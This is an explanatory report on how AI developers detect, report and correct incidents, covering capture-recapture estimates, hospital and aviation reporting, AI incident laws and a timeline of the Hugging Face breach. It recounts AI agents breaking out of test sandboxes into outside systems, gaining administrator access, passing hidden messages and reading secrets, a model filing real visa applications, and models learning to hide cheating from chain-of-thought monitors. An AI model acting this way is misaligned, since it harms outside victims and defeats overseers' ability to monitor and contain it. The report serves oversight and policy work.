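| Obvious | 100 | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Subtle | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

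The groups have the same three counts as before, so the formula still gives a total of 100 and a detection rate of 40%. The true rate is 20%, but no one could tell this from the counts.

Even a partial blind spot can inflate the estimated detection rate. For example, there might be 100 obvious failures and 100 subtle ones. If the company finds 60% of the obvious failures, the outsiders find 50%, and each finds 10% of the subtle ones, the company will have 70 finds and the outsiders 60, with about 31 on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 135 failures and a detection rate of 52%, but the company actually found 35% of the 200.

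The comparison can also make the company look worse than it is. If the company mostly looks for security problems and the outsiders mostly look for false statements, few failures will be on both lists. Both groups should therefore cover the same records and the same kinds of failure, but use different methods. Using different methods is hard in AI because people increasingly use AI models to read the records. If both groups use the same model, they will probably miss many of the same failures. Using a model from another developer would help, as would having people read a random sample of the records.

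### Checking reports against the records

An organisation can also carefully search a sample of old records for failures and count how many had already reached the people responsible for safety. Hospitals have done this on a large scale. Their staff are supposed to report cases in which care harms a patient, and reviewers can check patients' charts for cases that weren't reported.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, estimates how many harmful events hospitals' reporting systems capture. Physicians had already reviewed the charts of a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, looking for harm. The inspector general's office then asked the 189 hospitals involved whether their incident reporting systems contained the events the physicians had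 found. The systems had captured an estimated 14% of them.

Every hospital in the study had a reporting system, and administrators relied on it heavily to learn about problems. The administrators said that about 62% of all the events were ones staff had not thought of as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported in this case.

Classen and colleagues (2011) found an even larger gap in *"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*. They compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Voluntary reports found four events, and an automated check of the codes hospitals assign to diagnoses and treatments found 35. With the trigger tool, reviewers look through a chart for clues such as an order for an antidote, then investigate what happened, and a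 physician confirms any harm. This method found 354 events. The three methods together found 393, so voluntary reports caught about 1% of them.

These figures combine harm that nobody noticed with harm that people noticed but did not report. If staff noticed half of all events and reported 28% of those, the system would receive reports of 14% of events, just as it would if staff noticed only 14% and reported them all. A hospital would need better reporting in the first case and better monitoring in the second, but it can't tell which it needs from the number of reports alone.

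The reviews have limits too, because a chart contains only what somebody wrote down and reviewers can disagree about whether care caused the harm. Even the trigger tool missed about 10% of the events that the three methods found between them, and all three may have missed others. So the hospitals' true detection rates were probably lower than these studies suggest.

AI developers should find this kind of review easier than hospitals do. They can automatically save a transcript of everything an agent reads, writes and does, and use other models to search millions of transcripts. But they have to keep the right records and search all of them.

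### Anthropic's transcript searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It published the result on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

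Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. In such tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

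In the most serious case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and had identified all three incidents by the second. The earliest had happened in April. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything, so they could not have warned the company. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped it find the problem sooner.

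However, the review missed a set of tests that also had internet access, because Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts quickly and they overlooked these tests. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. One of the overlooked tests contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that this incident had gone unnoticed until August.

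Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic published these results on 9 September.

| Stage | What it covered | Incidents found, of the four now known |
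|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checks before 23 July | Tests as they ran | 0 |
| July review | 141,006 test runs | 3 |
| Gathering transcripts for METR, August | Tests the July review had overlooked | 1 |
| Wider search | About 481 million transcripts | 4, including the ones already known |

These numbers count strongly against Anthropic's ordinary monitoring, which caught none of the four incidents. Its pre-release tests had not revealed the risk either. The review began only because OpenAI had disclosed a failure, and without that disclosure all four incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

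The July review did much better, finding three of the four known incidents. Its true detection rate may be below 75%, because there may be incidents that Anthropic doesn't know about. Applying the formula from the fish example to the two searches gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents in total, which would mean that none remain undiscovered. That estimate could easily be too low, because the searches were far from independent. The same company ran both, used AI to read transcripts in both, and designed the second after learning what the first had missed.

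The wider search did include something like a seeded test, since it had to find four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. It found all four, which is reassuring, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its detection rate still goes down to about 40%. People designing a search are also likely to make sure it finds the cases they know about.

The published results also do not show how many incidents might be among the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside. Reading a random sample would help only a little. By the rule of three, reading 3,000 of them and finding no incidents would still leave a possible rate of up to 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts. A better test of a search for something so rare would be to plant a few hundred realistic incidents in the collection and count how many the full search finds.

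Anthropic did something similar by running its monitors on the incidents. Its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. The incidents were very realistic test cases, but there were only a few, and engineers who have just studied an incident may build a monitor that catches it better than it would catch other failures.

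Anthropic still deserves considerable credit for looking, after 23 July, for failures that nobody outside had accused it of. It ran a second search about 3,400 times larger than the first, and told the public that the first had been incomplete. A company that mainly wanted to look safe could have stopped at three incidents, since the victims it had contacted had noticed nothing. The searches revealed that Anthropic's monitoring had missed a great deal, but they are also good evidence that the company wants to know what it has missed.

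METR's investigation also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could provide the independent search that is still missing. It would be most useful if METR chose and searched its own sample before seeing Anthropic's results for it. Some failures will never be in a company's own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during AISI's own testing, which AISI reported on 4 August.

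### When training hides the evidence

Finding an incident is easier than finding out what is wrong with the model. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

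A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is still one of the most useful things a monitor can read, but training can make it less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grading system scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a developer lowers the score whenever a monitor sees a sign of cheating, the model can get a better score either by not cheating or by cheating without the sign. The grading system can't distinguish between the two, so training may encourage either.

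Suppose a model cheats in 100 out of 1,000 runs, and the monitor catches 80 of them by reading the model's reasoning. After training against the monitor, the model cheats in 60 out of 1,000 runs, and the monitor catches six. A chart of alarms over time would make the training look like a great success, because alarms have fallen by more than 90%, but cheating has fallen by only 40%. The monitor's detection rate has dropped from 80% to 10%, so the company now misses 54 cases instead of 20.

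OpenAI researchers saw this happen when they trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). When they penalised signs of cheating in the model's reasoning, it at first performed somewhat better. After enough training, it still cheated, but the monitor reading its reasoning could no longer detect most of the cheating. The researchers recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

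Developers have sometimes accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. OpenAI investigated one such case, and *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, assessed the findings. The reviewer thought that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing the affected models. He put the chance at perhaps 3% that the training had taught them to leave worrying goals out of their reasoning. If it had, these models would not be much more dangerous, but OpenAI could have lost an early warning about later ones.

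Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats three incidents at Anthropic mainly as evidence of poor process, and argues that the company should have changed its development process after noticing such an error. An auditor would want to know about these incidents before trusting a monitor that reads the models' reasoning, although they do not show that training hid a serious fault in any of the models.

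Pre-release tests have a similar problem. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, discusses a system card that describes developers running the same tests on many versions of a model and using the results to guide its training. If they continue until the model passes and then release it, every released model will pass, whether training has fixed the fault or only taught the model to do well on those tests. A pass then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence that the fault is fixed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly complains that readers have trouble telling whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies publish.

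Anthropic's newer results are hard to interpret for this reason. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models may be safer. Anthropic also found less biased reasoning in them on a test it had kept out of training, which is better evidence than a test used in training. But the company is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world.

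METR's guidance on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The two belong together because a fall in the number of incidents is good news only if the developer would still notice them. An auditor should ask which monitors and tests the developer used in training, including by accident, and give more weight to those it kept out of training.

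Even a good detection rate goes out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A developer that caught 17 of 20 seeded failures with last year's model should repeat the test with each new one, using seeds that don't depend on the model writing down what it is doing.

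## Setting up incident and near-miss reporting

When a monitor catches a failure, the person who reads the alert may fix the problem and tell nobody, or her company may investigate it thoroughly and keep the findings from everyone else who runs similar models. A good reporting system prevents both. It also produces a count of reports, which outsiders often treat as a measure of danger.

### Reading a count of reports

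The count depends on the number of failures, the company's detection rate and its reporting rate, which is the share of noticed failures that staff pass on to the people who should know:

reports = failures × detection rate × reporting rate

Suppose one company has 100 failures in a year, notices 80% of them and reports 90% of those, which makes 72 reports. Another has 200 failures, notices 20% of them and reports half of those, which makes 20 reports. A journalist comparing the two counts would probably conclude that the first company was more than three times as dangerous, although it had half as many failures.

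Amy Edmondson described this problem in hospitals in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She compared eight hospital units and found that those with better-regarded nurse managers had higher rates of detected drug errors. Nurses in those units seemed more willing to talk about mistakes. The sample is small, but the result fits the formula.

Changes over time are just as easy to misread. Suppose the second company improves its monitoring and encourages its staff to speak up. The next year it has 150 failures, notices half of them and reports 80% of those. The number of reports rises from 20 to 60, even though there were a quarter fewer failures. If a manager had instead started blaming people for bad news, the reporting rate might have halved, and the number of reports would have fallen to 10 without any gain in safety.

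A count can also rise because the company's agents did more work or because the company widened its definition of a failure. So a change in the count doesn't show whether the company is getting safer or more dangerous. If the reports are genuine and describe separate events, the count does give a minimum, so a company with 72 reports had at least 72 failures.

An auditor can estimate the number of failures by dividing the number of reports by the product of the detection rate and the reporting rate. She can estimate the detection rate by planting failures, and the reporting rate by checking what share of the alerts that staff recognised as failures led to a report. For the second company in its first year, 20 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) gives 200 failures. But if the detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the number of failures could be from about 130 to 400.

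A regulator who compares counts from different years should ask whether the company's workload, monitoring or definitions changed, and who noticed each failure first. If the company finds a growing share of its failures before outsiders do, its detection is probably improving.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

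The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead. NASA knows a lot about aviation and has no power to punish pilots. It has since received more than two million reports.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send NASA a report. The form has a strip with the reporter's name on it, which NASA stamps and returns as proof of the report. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA removes details that could identify anyone before adding reports to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer, but it can't order them to act.

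The FAA offers limited immunity to people who file reports. Its rules forbid it to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she sent her report within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. The violation must also not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years.

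NASA does not protect the identity of people who report accidents or crimes. It passes those reports, with names included, to accident investigators or the Justice Department. Without this exclusion, someone could use the reporting system to escape responsibility for a crash.

Airports and chart makers have corrected confusing markings and charts after alerts from NASA. Analysts can also find patterns in the reports that no single airline would see. One analysis found that pilots often confused clearances to 10,000 and 11,000 feet, which controllers pronounced "one zero thousand" and "one one thousand". NASA researchers also used the reports in early work on crew resource management. Airlines around the world now use this training to teach crews to share information and question each other's decisions.

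Critics point out that voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, and NASA itself warns users of the database about this. Pilots have the most reason to report mistakes for which the FAA might punish them, such as flying at the wrong altitude, so these are probably overrepresented.

In the early 2000s, NASA tried to measure incident rates directly by surveying more than 20,000 pilots about their recent flights. In 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press, partly because they might harm public confidence in airlines, and released some of them only after Congress objected. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, later found serious flaws in the survey. So an organisation that is very good at collecting reports may still have trouble measuring rates, and may be tempted to withhold them.

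NASA's system would need changes before AI companies could use it. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one a report described. NASA also promises protection to individuals, while most AI reporting rules apply to companies. The FAA's separate programme for airlines that disclose their own violations is probably the better model for frontier developers. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA finds out, stops it at once and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

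### What AI developers must report

As of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. Three American states have since passed laws. The first was California, whose SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text that the California Legislature enacted lists four kinds:

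- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
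- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

The legal research institute LawAI notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, and that three of the four kinds require actual harm. The California bill once went further, but amendments listed in an analysis for the California State Assembly restricted some kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

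Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. The Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a client briefing, also depends on harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

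American federal agencies have taken a different approach in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for highly capable AI.) The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator has set. This counts as an incident even if it harms no one and affects nothing outside the company. A control near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

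The guidance excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. That makes sense for a definition meant to single out models that misbehave on their own. A company still has to record these attacks somewhere, because they also show that a safeguard failed.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
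| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; the code of practice gives 2 to 15 days | In force; signing the code is voluntary |
| US federal guidance | Control incidents, with channels for near misses | No legal deadline | Voluntary |

Some older American laws also apply. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investors or consumers were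 harmed.

### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold. The breach hadn't killed or injured anyone, or come close to causing $1 billion in damage, so it didn't fit any of the law's first three kinds of incident, although it seemed to be the kind of event that lawmakers had wanted to hear about.

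The fourth kind is harder to rule out. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the law expressly excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks the answer under the state laws is far from clear.

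Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, found that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or one in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. A spokesperson for California's governor replied that the state had designed the law so it could be updated as threats changed.

Lawyers disagree about the EU's rules too. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which thought the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report anything, since the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If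 We're Lucky*, conclude that the breach was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, makes the case for reporting somewhat stronger. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious incidents that involve a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks. However, a company could reply that a voluntary code can't widen a definition in the Act. A developer that wanted to stay silent about a similar breach would have a respectable argument in both California and the EU.

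The models' behaviour would clearly count as a control incident under the federal guidance, because they took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and got past the controls meant to contain them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies the same definition to a less dramatic event that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the State Department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, although it did almost no harm.

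A high threshold also lowers the public count of incidents. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. The first summary could therefore reassure readers who don't know about the threshold by showing few incidents or none, even after a year in which models broke into several companies.

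### How quickly companies should report

Reporting deadlines usually start when the company discovers an incident, so they don't make detection faster. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by a few days at most, while better monitoring could have shortened it by weeks.

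A deadline could have shortened the delays in two other cases. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

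OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. A company often knows very little in the first few days, and if it must send a full account immediately, it will send either guesses or nothing. Allowing several short reports solves this problem. The EU's code asks for a first report within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

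The first report only needs to cover what happened, who might be affected, whether the danger is over and whom to phone. Investigators can add causes later. Regulators should expect some first reports to be wrong, and shouldn't punish a company for correcting them.

The company should warn people in danger before it deals with the paperwork. SB 53 requires a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an authority that can act, such as the police, within 24 hours. The federal guidance lists coordination with affected parties ahead of notifying the government and sharing information with the public. It also recommends a channel through which outsiders who notice strange activity by an agent can reach someone at the developer who will read their message. An organisation under attack shouldn't have to rely on a general inbox, as the Australian government did.

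### Choosing who receives the reports

The FAA's experience suggests that the body receiving candid reports shouldn't be the one that imposes penalties. California has partly separated these roles by having developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general can sue them for fines. But the office may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government, so it doesn't offer the protection NASA gives pilots.

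The federal government is still developing its reporting rules. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in autumn 2026, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the disclosure process. Congress hasn't passed a general reporting requirement, but a member has introduced a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

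NIST could perhaps play NASA's role, since it has technical staff and doesn't fine AI companies. But the guidance also creates channels for sharing information with the NSA, an intelligence agency, so some companies and many foreign governments may hesitate to report details of their weaknesses. A developer that operates in several places might also have to report one serious incident to California, New York, Illinois and Brussels, each on a different timetable. A common form would let its staff spend the first days stopping the danger instead of filling in four versions of the same report.

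Someone then has to read the reports. If an authority receives 10,000 near-miss reports a year and each takes two hours to read carefully, the work takes 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time analysts. If it employs only three and they pick reports at random, they will read about a quarter and miss most of the important ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the sorting of incident information among the choices California still has to make in carrying out its law.

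It helps if an analyst gives every report a short first reading, to pick out the few that need action that day and group the rest by cause, so that someone notices when five companies describe the same weakness. A common severity scale would also help. The federal guidance tells companies to score incident severity but leaves a shared scoring method to future work.

### Protecting companies that report

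A useful report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state can therefore sue over an incident that its own officials said didn't have to be reported. OpenAI might well have been sued even if it had said less, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed the suit.

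Suppose that reporting a failure would cost a company $10 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Staying silent would cost $20 million if someone else found out, but the company thinks there is only a 20% chance of that. The expected cost of silence is therefore $4 million, so a company that cares only about money will not report the failure.

A regulator can make reporting cheaper than silence in two ways. One is to raise the chance that a hidden incident is discovered, through audits, inspections and protection for employees who speak up. If that chance is 60%, silence costs an expected $12 million, which is more than reporting costs. The other is to lower the cost of reporting with a safe harbour, a promise not to punish a company for what it reports if it meets certain conditions. If the safe harbour cuts that cost to $3 million, reporting is cheaper than silence even at the original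 20% chance of discovery. Using both is better, because a safe harbour is worth little to a company that feels sure nobody will find out.

The protections in force are modest. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request. The European Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither protection stops a regulator from imposing a fine.

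Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a stronger proposal. At a November meeting, the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly thought that the usual standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. The recommendation doesn't bind state officials or private plaintiffs, and California filed its suit within days of the meeting. A company deciding whether to report an incident would also want to know whether regulators could penalise it after the 12 months end.

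A safe harbour that is too generous would let companies escape responsibility by confessing. The aviation rules suggest limits. A developer could qualify if it reported promptly, kept the evidence and made a fix the regulator accepted. It would lose the protection if it had broken the rules deliberately, left out important facts or let the same failure happen again. The regulator would promise not to use the report to punish the company, but in the excluded cases it could still act on evidence from other sources. People harmed by the incident should still be able to sue, since the regulator has no good reason to waive their claims.

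### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

The policy brief on reporting that GovAI published in September 2026 makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish which agent was responsible for an action.
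5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would do most to solve the threshold problem, since they would cover the Hugging Face breach and the visa forms even if no one was harmed. The fourth deserves more attention than it usually gets. A company that finds an AI agent in its network may not know whose model it is or whom to contact. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government testers, the companies that were breached and the developers' own disclosures. More reliable attribution would help outsiders report what developers miss and make it riskier for developers to stay silent about incidents.

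If companies must report every near miss, they may send thousands of trivial ones to be safe, and an analyst could easily overlook a serious report among them. A company might even flood the regulator on purpose to hide a serious report. The federal definition covers only near misses that present a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which should exclude most failed login attempts and harmless errors. A regulator could also ask for reports of serious incidents within 72 hours but collect near misses in a monthly file, with one line for each and details on request. The regulator would still see the patterns, and its analysts could concentrate on the urgent cases.

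Security is a harder problem, because detailed reports could help people evade safeguards and a database of them would be an attractive target for hackers. Software companies that learn of a flaw in their products commonly keep the technical details private until they have fixed it. AI developers could do the same by giving the regulator a full report and the public a shorter one. The short version should still give the date, the type of failure, the harm and who found it, because none of these would help an attacker much. A company that leaves out even these details is probably more concerned with its reputation than with security.

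Small firms worry about the workload. A large developer can hire a team to write reports, while a company of 20 people may have to take an engineer off other work. SB 53 deals with this partly by limiting its penalties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A short form can also keep the workload fairly small. Fifty near misses a year at two hours each would take 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time.

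However, a reporting duty that covers only the largest developers would miss much of the danger. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents built on them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. The developer of a downloaded model can't see what it does on other people's computers, so a duty on developers alone would produce no report. The first person to notice would probably be a victim or an outside researcher. SB 53 also lets the public report critical safety incidents, but those incidents have to meet the same high threshold.

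## Following a failure from discovery to correction

A reporting system informs the right people of a failure, but they may then do very little about it. An outsider can check what they did by tracing one failure from the moment it occurred to the test that showed the correction worked. A company would have trouble faking this history, because the dates have to agree with computer logs, emails and the records of whoever was affected. The outsider should choose the failure herself, since most companies would offer one they had handled well.

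### Five intervals to record

| Interval | It ends when | A long one suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection | Someone at the company recognises the failure | Weak monitoring |
| Detection to containment | The failure can do no further harm | Nobody has the authority or the tools to stop the work |
| Detection to notice | The people affected have a warning they can act on | The company wants a complete story first, or hopes to avoid telling one |
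| Notice to correction | The company has changed whatever allowed the failure | The repair competes with other work and loses |
| Correction to proof | Someone has tested the change and found that it works | Nobody's job includes checking |

The second and third intervals both start at detection because a company can stop a failure and warn people at the same time. The fourth interval is negative if the company finishes its repair before telling anyone. That may be fine when the company can remove all the danger itself, but not when the people affected need to fix a security hole of their own.

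The time of detection is the hardest to establish. An alert may go off days before anyone reads it, and an engineer may see something odd weeks before a manager understands what it means. It is best to record all these times, because the gaps between them often show where the programme is weak.

Averages of these intervals can mislead. Suppose a company had ten failures last year and detected each in one day. It then searches its old records and finds two more that had each gone unnoticed for 60 days. Its average time to detection jumps from one day to almost eleven, even though it has become better at finding failures. A regulator who punished the company for the new average would discourage it from searching.

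### Tracing the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good failure to practise on because OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of many of the events to the minute. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that all the agents shared.

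In May, agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory. By 26 May they had also exploited it to fetch web pages, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 26 June the agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

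The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Responders then found the intrusion, took the service offline and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July, with the known routes blocked. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents used leaked passwords and unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

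At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about strange activity in Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public.

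If the failure began with the first intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July, detection took eight days, containment began five and a half hours later, and notification took one day, so the slow part was monitoring. If it began on 26 May, when agents first reached the internet without permission, the slow part was getting people who had seen the problem to stop it. Someone at OpenAI noticed almost at once, but containment took 40 days, until 5 July, and lasted less than three days. Both accounts are true, but an outsider who recorded only the July dates would miss the second delay.

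### Looking for causes

Root-cause analysis means asking why a failure happened, then why that cause arose, and so on until reaching causes the organisation can change. A serious failure usually has several causes. One test of a proposed cause is whether the failure would probably still have happened without it.

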